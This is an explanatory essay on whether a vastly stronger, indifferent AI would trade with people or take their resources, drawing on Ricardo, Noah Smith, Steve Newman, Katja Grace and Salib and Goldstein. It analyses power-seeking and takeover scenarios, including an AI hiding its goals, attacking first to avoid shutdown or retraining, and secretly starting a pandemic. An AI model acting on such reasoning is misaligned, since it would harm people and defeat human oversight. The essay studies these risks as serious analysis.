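# Can a far stronger AI widen its options through trade without leaving people worse off?

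## What it means to gain options without reducing someone else's

An artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people would still need energy, materials and space for its machines, and people hold much of all three. It could build what it lacked, buy it or take it. Some economists, legal scholars and AI writers argue that buying would remain worthwhile for the AI however capable it became, and that people would benefit. Others reply that trade ends once the land, energy and matter that people use are worth more to the AI than anything people can supply. The two sides disagree partly because they use the terms "power" and "worse off" differently.

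### Power as a range of outcomes

Power here means an agent's options, the range of outcomes it can bring about, whatever its goals. An agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, so a person, a firm or a machine may qualify. A farmer with a field, a well and some savings can plant wheat, plant vines, or sell up and move to town. A neighbour with only a field has fewer options, so the first farmer has more power even if both plant wheat.

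In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. He explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that space, time, energy and matter help with nearly every goal, so even a robot built only to play chess would have a use for more of them.

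The philosopher Christian Tarsney gives the idea a mathematical form in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries open to it, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. One position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. If we know only that an agent wants something and picks whatever has the highest expected value by its own values, then given a choice between two such positions, it is more likely than not to pick the one that gives more power.

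A small example shows how extra options can help an agent without ever hurting it. Suppose there are three outcomes, A, B and C, each equally likely to be the agent's favourite. One position allows A or B, and the other allows all three. If the favourite is C, which happens a third of the time, the agent strictly prefers the larger position. Otherwise, it can get its favourite from either position and can choose by tossing a coin. It therefore picks the larger position two-thirds of the time.

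Tarsney also proves a stronger result for cases where the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. From any lottery in the smaller set, the agent could then shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. So it picks the larger set with probability 1, and it will even accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get that set. An agent's options expand in roughly this way when it gets more of an all-purpose resource such as money, energy or computing power, which raises its chances of success at whatever it tries.

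In practice, one set of options rarely contains all of another. Most choices add some options and remove others, and Tarsney shows that many such choices can't be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) instead measures power by how well an agent could do from its current position, averaged over many possible goals. This gives every position a number, but the number depends on which goals are included in the average. Tarsney thinks the prediction that agents will seek power is firmest for those with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, and the dispute about trade concerns roughly that kind of AI.

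### Making, exchanging and taking

A reason to want more options doesn't determine how an agent gets them. The agent can make new things, find better ways to use what it has, trade with others, or take what they have. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, mentions all of these. He expects AI systems to develop solar and fusion energy, and also to go after other parties' resources by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

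In *The Dark Side of the Force*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguishes production and exchange, which increase total wealth, from predation, which only moves wealth from one owner to another, minus whatever the two sides waste in the struggle. He treats both as economic activities, since a person deciding whether to plant a field or raid a neighbour's weighs costs and returns either way, and he complains that economists had studied production and neglected predation.

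In practice, gaining options is hard to separate from reducing someone else's. A solar farm on common pasture produces electricity but takes away grazing land. The same difficulty arises in trade, because what a party can get by agreement depends on what would happen without one. Hirshleifer writes that all choices "take place in the shadow of conflict", and a threat can change a price even if nobody carries it out.

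The hopeful argument starts with trade and relies on a few terms. Gains from trade are the amounts by which an exchange leaves both parties better off than they would be without it. A producer has an absolute advantage in something if it can produce it with fewer inputs than another producer. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up by using a resource in a particular way. A producer has a comparative advantage in something if its opportunity cost of producing it is lower than another producer's. A party can have a comparative advantage without an absolute advantage in anything. In an example from Macmillan's *Comparative Advantage and Gains from Trade*, Brazil is worse than the United States at building both large and small jets, but it specializes in small ones and both countries end up with more of each.

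### Worse off than what?

Gains from trade are measured against what each side would have without the trade, so people can gain from a trade and still be worse off than they were before the other side arrived. Suppose a village harvests 100 bushels of grain a year. A newcomer settles upstream and is able to divert the river, which would leave the village with 30. The newcomer proposes a deal instead: the villagers work for it, and they have 40 bushels a year in all. There is no violence, and both sides agree voluntarily. Leaving aside the effort of the work, the villagers are right to accept, because they get 10 bushels more than if they refused. But they still have 60 fewer than before the newcomer arrived.

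Whether the deal leaves the village worse off depends on what we compare the 40 bushels with, and there are at least three possible baselines. The first is what the villagers had before the newcomer came. For people and AI, this is the pre-AI baseline, or how well off people were before the AI existed. The second is what the villagers would have now if they had been left alone. The third is what they would get if the talks failed, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point.

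In the example, what the village had before and what it would have alone are both 100, but the two can differ. If a drought would have cut the harvest to 50 with or without the newcomer, the deal leaves the villagers with 40, which is 60 less than they had before but only 10 less than they would have had alone. Similarly, some decades after a powerful AI arrives, human living standards would hardly have stayed the same without it, and they might have risen or fallen a lot. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, merges the two quantities into a single "no-interaction baseline" and focuses on the gap between that baseline and the disagreement point. The simplification does little harm to his argument, but anyone measuring how much people have lost to an AI will need to decide which quantity to compare against.

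The gap between baseline and disagreement point matters most because a voluntary deal guarantees a party only its disagreement point. No villager has a reason to accept less than 30, but bargaining doesn't guarantee a return to 100. Mohseni writes that an agreement can be "peaceful, efficient, and acceptable to both parties" and still leave the weaker one worse off than if they had never met.

How far above 30 the villagers end up depends on their leverage, meaning what they can withhold from the newcomer or the harm they can do to it. They may hold out for 100 or more if the newcomer cannot work its land without them, but they may have to settle for 31 if it has machines that do the job nearly as well.

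In this example, trade would not leave the village worse off if the newcomer could not touch the river or had no use for the water. The village could refuse any deal and stay at 100, so any deal it accepted would leave it at 100 or better. The usual textbook case for trade also assumes that each country can turn down an offer and go on as before. It applies to a far stronger AI only if people can turn down its offers and keep what they have.

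That condition can fail even if the AI threatens nobody. The newcomer might legally buy the water from whoever owned the land upstream. Mohseni likewise argues that when an AI outbids people for land, energy and materials, it reduces what they could fall back on, even though it uses no force.

This leaves open which comparison is morally right. Mohseni uses the pre-AI baseline because he is examining the hope that people will be better off with AI around, and he acknowledges that a standard of fair division would judge some outcomes differently. A village with 101 bushels beside a newcomer with a million is no worse off than its baseline but might still feel unfairly treated. Bushels also measure goods, not options, so a village that eats well on the newcomer's terms may still have fewer options than before.

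### The AI that the dispute assumes

The AI in question is far more capable than people. It is also indifferent to them, and its goal is open-ended.

An indifferent AI gives no weight to human welfare for its own sake, but it is not hostile. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) imagines an AI that wants zinc to make paperclips and can either buy it from its owners at the market price or steal it. In deciding, the AI ignores the harm theft would do to the owners but gives a lot of weight to how they might respond. Thompson argues that such an AI would often stop well short of taking everything, so one can assume indifference without expecting the worst.

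*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, divides the universe into regions and lets an agent's total value be the sum of the values it places on each region's final state. The agent is indifferent to a region if that value is the same whatever state the region ends up in. In this model, an indifferent agent has no reason to leave the region alone. If some course of action there yields more resources than it uses, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them, and the agent can use the surplus elsewhere, it gains by taking that action. The agent trades only while trade brings it more than it could get by force or other means. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call their theorems simple and concede that real physics has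 no such clean boundaries between regions. Still, the model establishes that an AI's indifference to us gives no assurance that it would leave us alone.

A goal is open-ended if more resources would always help the agent achieve more of it, so that the agent never fully meets it. One example is "make as many paperclips as possible". An AI whose goal is to make a thousand paperclips would soon have no use for another tonne of zinc, so its goal is mostly not open-ended. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* even gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Assuming that an AI has an open-ended goal therefore excludes some possible AIs, and one with modest goals would give people much less to worry about.

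The disputed claim is that trade protects people whatever the AI cares about, so the case of an AI that already cares about them doesn't test it. A newcomer who cared about the villagers would count their lost harvest as its own loss. It might leave the river where it was, or pay 100 bushels for work worth 60. Its concern would keep the villagers safe, and they might be just as safe if they had nothing to sell.

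The likelihood of an indifferent AI is a separate question, and the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the usual arguments have not made the case for expecting one. The fact that power would help an agent doesn't mean the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He reports asking GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused on sensible moral grounds. A chat reply is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power, but his logical point doesn't depend on it. Anyone who predicts that an AI will seize what people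 have also needs an argument that it will care very little about them. The economists and their critics disagree about what trade would do for people if such an AI did arrive.

Some hold that comparative advantage would keep people worth trading with even if the AI were better at every task, because it would always have some more valuable use for its own time and computing power. Others rely on law and repeated dealing, and argue that an AI able to own property, make contracts and expect future business would do better by trade than by conquest. Critics of both views argue that trade would last only until the AI could gain more from using the land, energy and matter that people live on than it could ever gain from people's work.

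## The view that comparative advantage keeps people worth trading with

Comparative advantage is a two-hundred-year-old result about foreign trade, and several writers expect it to hold between people and a more capable AI.

### Ricardo's theorem, and an AI that buys meals

In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), David Ricardo imagined that England needs 100 men for a year to make some quantity of cloth and 120 to make some quantity of wine, while Portugal needs only 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine. Portugal has an absolute advantage in both, yet it gains by leaving the cloth to England. If Portugal trades its wine for England's cloth, it gets the cloth for the labour of 80 men instead of 90, and England gets the wine for the labour of 100 instead of 120. In a footnote, Ricardo applied the same reasoning to individuals. If one man beats another by a fifth at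 making hats and by a third at making shoes, both do better when the more skilled man makes only shoes and the other makes only hats.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 1,000 designs or 500 meals, while a person can make one design or two meals. The AI gives up two designs for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a design. So the person has a comparative advantage in cooking, although the AI cooks 250 times as fast.

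The person cooks for an hour and sells both meals for two designs. An hour spent designing would have produced only one, so the person gains a design. The AI would have needed 14.4 seconds to cook the meals itself, enough time to make four designs. It pays two instead, so it gains two designs an hour, or 0.2% of its output. Both sides would gain at any price between one and four designs for the pair of meals, but their combined gain is never more than three designs.

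The trade is still worthwhile if the AI improves equally at both tasks. An AI that makes 10,000 designs or 5,000 meals an hour still gives up two designs for each meal it cooks, and it still gains two designs by buying from the person, though that is now only 0.02% of its output. Uneven improvement can end the trade. If the AI learned to cook 2,000 meals an hour and got no better at designing, it would give up half a design for each meal, as the person does, and neither would gain from a sale. If it became an even faster cook, the person would have the comparative advantage in designs and would have to switch from cooking to designing. Ricardo describes a similar case, in which England finds a better way to make wine and Portugal's wine exports stop, though nothing in Portugal has changed.

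Ricardo's result also depends on capital and labour staying in their own countries. He thought they mostly would, because owners distrust foreign governments and people dislike leaving home. If they could move freely, he wrote, English capitalists and the consumers of both countries would be better off if both goods were made in Portugal. On his figures, two lots of each good take 360 men if each country specializes, but only 340 if everyone works in Portugal with Portuguese productivity. England keeps its cloth industry because its workers and capital stay in England. No such border separates people and AI, so land that grows food could hold solar panels instead, and electricity that heats a house could run a computer.

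### Smith on the scarcity of computing power

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) applied the theorem to a future in which AI does every job better than any person. He thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that most people would still have well-paid work, much of it similar to what they do now.

His argument depends on what he calls producer-specific constraints, which limit one producer and not another. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still employs the secretary, because his hours are limited and he earns more by making deals. For AI, the limit is computing power ("compute"). The world has a limited supply at any time, and human brains and muscles use none of it.

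In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power can either run an AI doctor for a one-hour appointment worth $1,000 or do electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus the value of whatever the human does with the free hour, and she is unlikely to find other work worth $1,200. So the human doctor keeps the appointment, even though the AI's would be worth five times as much.

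Many technologists replied that computing power will become extremely cheap. Smith answers that no amount of computing power would make comparative advantage irrelevant. He argues that as more AI makes society richer, society spends more on what AI does best, so the opportunity cost of using AI for less valuable tasks keeps rising.

That answer holds only if valuable uses of AI keep pace with its supply. On Smith's figures, the doctor sees the patient only while the computing power has another use worth at least $800 more than her next-best work. If engineering jobs ran short and the computing power's next-best use fell to $500, the AI would see the patient instead. An AI with an open-ended goal is unlikely to run out of uses for its computing power, which helps Smith's case, but it would also always have more uses for land and energy.

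A 2026 essay on the economics website Econlib gives a physical reason to expect a scarcity of computing power. The cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, but the essay estimates that chip density can rise only about 140-fold more before a chip's parts are one atom wide. It adds that demand for computing power rises faster than its unit cost falls. But a limit on chip density doesn't limit how many chips factories can make, so the physical argument for scarcity is weaker than it might seem.

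Smith also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits. He imagines a society so rich that customers would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. The economist Daniel Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, adds that customers may want a human to do certain things even when a machine does them better. Chess, for example, is still very popular, though computers have beaten the best players since 1997.

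An indifferent AI that kept its own earnings would buy from people only what served its goal, so it would not spend money on haircuts or on watching people play chess. Ricardo's theorem would still apply to the purchases it did make, but most of the customers Smith describes would be missing. Smith lists as one of his worries the possibility that AI will come to own its means of production, but he does not work out what would follow.

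### Newman on quality, speed and overhead

Steve Newman (2024), in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, replied that Smith's model omits factors that matter little between human workers but could matter a lot between people and AI. One is the lower quality of human work. Few patients would choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, and few firms would trust a van to a human driver if AI drove more safely. Most jobs also use up valuable materials, and Newman sees little reason to give them to a person if an AI would make something better from them.

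A reader of Newman's essay defended Smith by arguing that the AI surgeon may be better, but its time would be so valuable in research that hardly anyone could afford to have it operate. This argument works when a less skilled worker wastes only time, but less well when the worker can also spoil something expensive. Suppose the ingredients for the two meals are worth ten designs, and the person ruins a fifth of them while the AI would ruin none. The ruined ingredients are worth two designs, which cancels the AI's entire gain.

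Newman also worries about the overhead of dealing with people. The AI has to find the right person, agree on a price and explain the job, and it could finish many jobs in less time than it would take to explain them. In the meals example, the AI's gain of two designs is worth 7.2 seconds of its time, so if ordering and checking the meals takes longer than that, the AI does better to cook. Even at the lowest price the person could accept, one design for both meals, the limit is only 10.8 seconds.

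For an AI ten times as fast at both tasks, those limits are a tenth as long. But it might write its instructions faster, or have a simpler program, whose time is less valuable, deal with people instead. It could also give the same instructions to a million cooks. Newman's objection is therefore strongest for small, unusual jobs and weaker for large amounts of routine work.

Newman also doubts that people could retrain fast enough, and Smith shares this worry. Smith imagines that AI takes over medicine for ten years, until its computing power is put to better use elsewhere. By then the medical schools have declined, and few people know how to be doctors.

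### Energy, land and the case for limits

Smith had already named a more serious exception in his original essay. People don't need computing power, but they and AI both need energy. If the owners of AI could turn more energy directly into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel, electricity or even food. Smith writes that "it could make economic sense to starve human beings" to make more AI. Something similar happened to horses after the car arrived, because the urban land and human care they needed had more profitable uses. Smith also gives the examples of farming companies that use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and of a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s, which historians think was made worse by growing crops for export.

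Smith thought in 2024 that this exception might never apply, because turning energy into computing power is hard and expensive. He cited Rock's Law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over the same period, so he inferred that something other than energy limits the supply of chips. If people have no use for that limiting factor, competition for energy need not become severe.

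In emails published in *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman (2024) pressed Smith on this point by asking him to imagine an overlord of the planet who cares only about increasing material wealth. Computing power is limited today, but the overlord can build more chip factories, and the materials, land and electricity that keep people alive could help build them. Newman asked why the overlord would use any of these resources on "inefficient human workers". Employing people would mean giving up the factories that those resources could have built.

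Smith compared that case to the textbook economy in which one person owns everything and everyone else starves, and he did not claim that comparative advantage would save people there. He wrote that he didn't know whether the overlord could keep turning energy into computing power, because that depended on technology. He also conceded Newman's point about Rock's Law, which was that even if each new factory costs more, the world as a whole could keep building factories, and could fall back on the previous generation if the newest became too expensive.

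Smith instead proposed that governments limit the electricity going to data centres, which would create the scarcity of AI that his argument depends on. They could also nationalize natural resources and pay the proceeds to the public, as Alaska does with some of its oil money. By the end, Smith and Newman broadly agreed that people would have plenty of work if nature or the law limited the supply of AI, and could do without work if governments shared out the wealth. Without any of these, a large part of the population could become destitute, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced every human skill. Newman said he did not expect any serious natural limit on the supply of AI.

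Their emails leave quality and overhead unresolved but considerably narrow the original disagreement. Newman had objected in his essay that Smith's argument moved from economics to politics once it relied on governments to keep energy affordable. That seems right, and Smith has since emphasized the political part more. When he reposted his own essay in his newsletter, Noahpinion, in 2026, he wrote in a new introduction that the danger is less that AI will take every job than that it will "gobble up all the land and energy". He now reads the essay as a case for some legal limit on data centres, though perhaps not a hard cap.

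In Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, another post from 2026, Smith explains why he would not impose strict limits yet. Data centres use more than 7% of American electricity, and their share is growing quickly. But building them is the main source of growth in the American economy, and many people would lose their jobs and savings under a ban. In the longer run he favours either reserving some natural resources for people or redistributing the income from AI.

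These limits constrain an AI only if governments can enforce them. Smith thinks it unlikely that a few owners of AI and their robot armies could overthrow the state. That assumption is reasonable for most of his essay, because he is writing about AI that people own. But the limits would not protect anyone from an AI strong enough to ignore a limit on its electricity.

### Grace on ants

Katja Grace (2023) argues in the blog essay *We don't trade with ants* that much of what ants could offer us is skill. They could clean the insides of pipes, mend cracks in places we can't reach, drive other insects off crops and move out of our kitchens when asked. We could get almost none of this by force, since killing the ants would leave us only their dirt and a few crumbs. Grace thinks that people who cite ants to dismiss trade with a far stronger AI miss this because they imagine trade as a swap of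 fixed objects, which the stronger party could simply take.

Grace estimates what it would cost to hire an ant colony. An ant eats about two milligrams of food a day, so a million ants need two kilograms, which costs about $3 if the food is sugar. She raises the wage to $5 a day to tempt them away from foraging. One kind of ant takes weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony needs three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram animal, it moves about 70 grams a day, and she guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than 50 grams. The colony could therefore clean the floor for $5 a day, while light cleaning by people costs about $35 an hour. She makes clear that these are rough guesses, but the ants would still be cheaper if her estimates were off by a fairly large amount.

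She thinks we don't hire ants because we can't communicate with them. We can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it, and an ant may lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. An AI wouldn't face this obstacle because it could talk to us. We also wouldn't need to grasp all of its ideas. She points out that even being able to tell ants "go over there and we won't kill you" would help both us and them.

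The ants in that example do better to accept than to refuse, but like the villagers by the river, they have still lost their home. A party that can make an offer can also make a threat. We can't force ants to clean a pipe partly because we can't tell them what will happen if they refuse, but an AI could tell people. Skill is harder to steal than zinc, but a strong enough party doesn't have to pay a fair price for it. Slave owners, for example, extracted skilled work from people for centuries.

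A stronger party can sometimes also use another creature's skills without bargaining with it. Grace notes that farmers have used ants against crop pests since about AD 400, without communicating with the ants.

Grace concedes that ants can do many things we can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything people can. At that point, she writes, we will be less useful to AI than ants could be to us if they could communicate. But she argues that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful. An AI might dominate the world while still having plenty of small uses for people, and even a person with no useful skill could save it some trouble by moving out of the way. Her argument gives good reason to doubt that a powerful AI would find people useless straight away, but much less reason to think they would stay useful.

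### Tabarrok on working beside cleverer people

Tabarrok (2025) draws on economic history in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do any task people now do. Tabarrok points out that machines have taken over almost all the tasks people did in 1800, yet workers have received between 50% and 60% of national income for at least two centuries.

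He explains this by automation's effects on the rest of the economy. Automation makes goods cheaper, so people have more to spend on other things, including things that take a lot of labour to make. It makes investment in machines more profitable, so each worker has more equipment and produces more. It also creates new tasks. The printing press removed most of the labour of copying a book, but people then wanted so many more books that the number of authors grew.

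Tabarrok anticipates the objection that earlier machines each did a narrow task, while AGI would resemble an influx of new workers who can do anything. He replies that a similar influx has already happened. Over the past three centuries, larger populations, cities, better transport and global communications have added tens or hundreds of millions of people to each worker's labour market. Workers of below-average ability now compete with far more people who are better at every job, yet they earn much more than their predecessors did, because the most able people can't do everything at once. A university teacher can't also spend the day on an assembly line. Tabarrok argues that AGI would face limits of its own, so it too would specialize and trade.

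The comparison is a good answer to the claim that being worse at everything makes a worker unemployable, but it is less useful for predicting what happens when the better workers are machines. A brilliant engineer eats about as much as a less able worker and takes about as long to raise and educate, so no employer could quickly turn one labourer's food and housing into another engineer. An AI with enough chip factories could do something close to that by using land and electricity to make more machine workers. The steady share of income that went to workers is also less useful for prediction, because it comes from a period in which machines always left some necessary tasks to people, whereas AGI by definition would leave none.

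In *What About The Horses?* (2025), Tabarrok responds to readers who had pointed to what happened to horses when engines replaced them. He argues that people are not perfect substitutes for AI the way horses were for engines, and that people, unlike horses, can use new machines to become more productive. He adds that people own the AI and will spend some of its earnings on things that other people make. He acknowledges that history makes his conclusion plausible but doesn't prove it mathematically. His point about spending doesn't hold for an AI that owns itself, and the same was true of Smith's example of expensive haircuts.

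### What the theorem leaves open about pay

Ricardo's theorem determines who should do which task to maximize the parties' combined output, but not what each of them earns. About a fifth of the people in Africa are undernourished today, although every one of them has a comparative advantage in something.

The same gap appears in the economic models closest to the AI case. Susskind explains that economists now often model automation by lining up all the tasks in an economy, with machines doing those on one side of a cut-off and people doing the rest. Mathematically, these models match models of trade between two countries, with machines and workers in place of the countries and tasks in place of goods. Even if machines are better at every task, some tasks can still fall to people, since leaving workers idle would be wasteful. But Susskind warns that this doesn't show whether those tasks would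 pay enough to live on. The Econlib essay, though generally optimistic, also accepts that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide their gains.

In the meals example, the AI will never pay more than four designs for an hour of the person's cooking, because it can make both meals itself by giving up four designs. Suppose an hour's worth of food, rent and energy costs the person five designs. Trading still leaves the person better off than refusing to trade, so the theorem holds, but the person can't earn enough to live on. The gain from trade isn't tied to the cost of living, which may rise if the AI wants the same land and energy.

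Smith now puts this question at the centre of his argument. In his Noahpinion post on data centres, he writes that if people can't earn enough for a decent life, "it's still game over for humanity", and that a decent life requires some minimum share of natural resources. He still expects people to have something to sell, but he relies on redistribution or resources reserved for people to ensure they can live.

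## The view that law and repeated dealing make trade cheaper than conquest

People whose work no longer paid enough to live on could still live on what they own, if a stronger AI let them keep it. Some writers think it would, because fighting uses up resources, AIs may need law for their dealings with one another, and an AI that keeps the peace can keep trading with people for years. This argument depends less on how much people can produce, though one version still requires them to have something to sell.

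### Hanson on living off property

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. He expects them to want a place where they could sell their skills, buy things cheaply and not fear for their lives or property. Few, he thinks, would look for stupid and sickly natives or consult a survey of the natives' values. Hanson thinks we should choose our future robots, by which he means AIs in general, in the same way, because what they want matters little if they get it mainly through agreed exchanges.

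Hanson compares people's position, once AIs are vastly more capable than they are, to that of a retiree choosing a country to live in. She needs the locals to respect her property, but she doesn't need them to hire her. If AIs keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, Hanson expects people's "retirement income" to buy them a comfortable place in a very rich world.

Legal protection of property partly solves a problem that comparative advantage leaves open. If AIs bid up the rent on land tenfold, a tenant may starve, but someone who owns ten fields and lives off one becomes much richer. Many people own little besides their ability to work, though, and protecting property doesn't help them unless someone also shares the income with them.

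The comparison with retirement is also incomplete because the citizens of a host country expect to grow old themselves, so they have their own reasons to keep savings and pensions safe. An AI doesn't expect to become a person, so it would need some other reason to uphold people's property.

### Barnett on working inside existing institutions

Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI start-up Mechanize, wrote in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* in April 2024 that probably no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AIs whose goals differ from ours to campaign for legal rights, get jobs and exchange their labour for property. He thinks such AIs could well leave people better off, because specialization makes both sides richer.

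Barnett compares such AIs to genetically engineered humans, who might eventually outsmart everyone else but who he expects would mostly work within existing institutions. The comparison is a fair reply to the claim that intelligence alone leads to rebellion. It is less helpful for predicting how an indifferent AI would act, because engineered humans would presumably still have friends, families and consciences.

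He sets out the incentives more fully in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, using the example of an AI that has roughly human abilities and wants as many paperclips as possible. If it steals or uses violence, it risks prison or deactivation, which would stop it from making paperclips. If the law lets it own property, it can buy or make them. Without such rights, whoever controls it can do what they like with it, so it has good reason to hide what it wants. He would still keep some controls on AIs.

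A reader replied in the comments that the AI would look for gains outside whatever limits the law set. Owning property would get it more paperclips, but also secretly starting a pandemic might get it even more. In the reader's example, an AI expects to double its wealth if the people it deals with die, and it runs a 40% risk of discovery. Suppose it has 100 and would lose everything if discovered. Starting the pandemic then gives it a 60% chance of having 200, which is worth 120 on average, more than the 100 it would otherwise keep.

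Barnett answered that people's goals differ too, and that whether they fight depends on their incentives and institutions. He accepts that his argument fails for an AI that values theft for its own sake, but thinks such AIs would be rare. The reader thought that a strong wish to fit in does a lot to keep people peaceful, and that an AI may not share it.

The reader's argument seems stronger, since an AI can gain from a crime without valuing crime for its own sake. But the example also shows that law can deter an AI, which would do better to leave people alone if the risk of discovery rose above 50%. Barnett's case therefore depends on how reliably the authorities can catch an AI. He makes that case for an AI about as capable as a person, and a far more capable one would be harder to catch.

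### A game in which both sides attack

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, give the most detailed version of the argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They start from current law, under which an AI is its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would replace it with one that shares 80%, and the police and courts would back the company. The AI can foresee this and can't achieve its own goal once it is shut down, so it has a reason to attack first.

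Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with two players, humans and AIs. Each can leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. For humans, attacking includes shutting AIs down or retraining them. The payoffs are as follows.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

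If the other side attacks, a player gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the other side holds back, a player gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better in both cases, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Only the order of the payoffs matters. That order follows from assuming that a winner can use what the loser had, that fighting destroys some of it, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. Threatening fines or other penalties wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects its owner to shut it down has nothing more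 to lose.

### Why a right not to be harmed would fall short

The law could forbid people to delete an AI or change its goals without its consent, but still let its owner make it work all day for the owner's purposes. Salib and Goldstein suppose that under such a law an obedient AI would get a payoff of 1,500 and the people exploiting it would get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by fighting, and people would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone, so the result is a kind of peace in which the AI obeys and people exploit it.

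But a small change in the payoffs makes that peace impossible. Suppose a one-sided attack brings the attacker 3,999 instead of 5,000. Both sides would still attack in the original game, but people and an obedient AI now have only 3,999 to divide. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obedience, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, so no division gives both of them enough.

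Such a right is also hard for the AI to trust, because whatever it gives the AI comes out of people's share, so people always have a reason to withdraw it. If people expect the AI to grow stronger, they also have a reason to attack while they can still win. Salib and Goldstein therefore look for rights that would make both sides richer.

### How small trades add up

They propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing power, and later make a similar trade.

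Without enforcement, even a small exchange is a prisoner's dilemma, since each side does best by breaking the deal while the other keeps it. Salib and Goldstein imagine a good worth 1 to the seller and 6 to the buyer, who offers 3 for it. If a court would enforce the deal, both will keep it, and each ends up with 3 instead of 1. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue means people can't get better terms by threatening to damage it.

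A successful attack gains the attacker 5,000 but ends the game. Each trade gains each side only 3, but the two sides can keep trading, and after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001. If both expect to trade at least that often, both do better to keep the peace.

Salib and Goldstein don't consider that an AI might value later gains less than earlier ones. In a footnote they write that including this discounting would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but it could mean that no number of trades is enough. If the AI values each trade at a fixed fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − *d*) to it. That is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the AI could discount the future by nearly 20% a year and still prefer trade, but with one a week it could discount it by only about 3%. So the argument works well only for an AI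 that is patient or trades with people on a large scale.

The argument also requires that neither side knows when trading will end. If both knew which trade would be the last, each would do better to attack then, since 5,000 is more than 3 and there would be no later trade to lose. Each would then want to attack one trade earlier, before the other did, and so on back to the first trade. Salib and Goldstein accept this and think it is plausible to assume that trading has no known end. That assumption is less plausible for an AI that expects to need people less each year.

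The 5,000 also has to include everything an attacker will ever gain. An AI that had seized the world's land and chip factories would go on using them. Suppose it gained 4 from them in each period, while trade with people would have brought it 3. The total gain from trade would then always be lower, however long trade lasted. Repeated dealing makes peace the better choice for the AI only if people add something that it couldn't produce as well with their resources.

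Even when peace gives both sides their highest payoff, each has to believe that the other will keep it. A side that expects an attack does better by attacking too, which gets it 1,000 instead of 0. If long-run trade is worth 5,001 to each side, a side should hold back only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the other will too. It needs to be more than 50% sure if trade is worth 6,000, and only about 17% sure if trade is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein think law would help even if it changed nobody's payoffs, because granting AIs enforceable rights would show that people meant to trade.

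They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. A review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging for AIs about as strong as people, but they are weaker evidence about a far stronger one, because neither Hindus nor Muslims could have cheaply replaced the other group with machines.

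### The AIs that Salib and Goldstein exclude

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of "moderate power", which could do people great harm but would run a real risk in a war. They don't claim that rights would restrain an AI that could reliably defeat humanity and needed nothing from people. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first candidates for rights are that powerful and self-sufficient.

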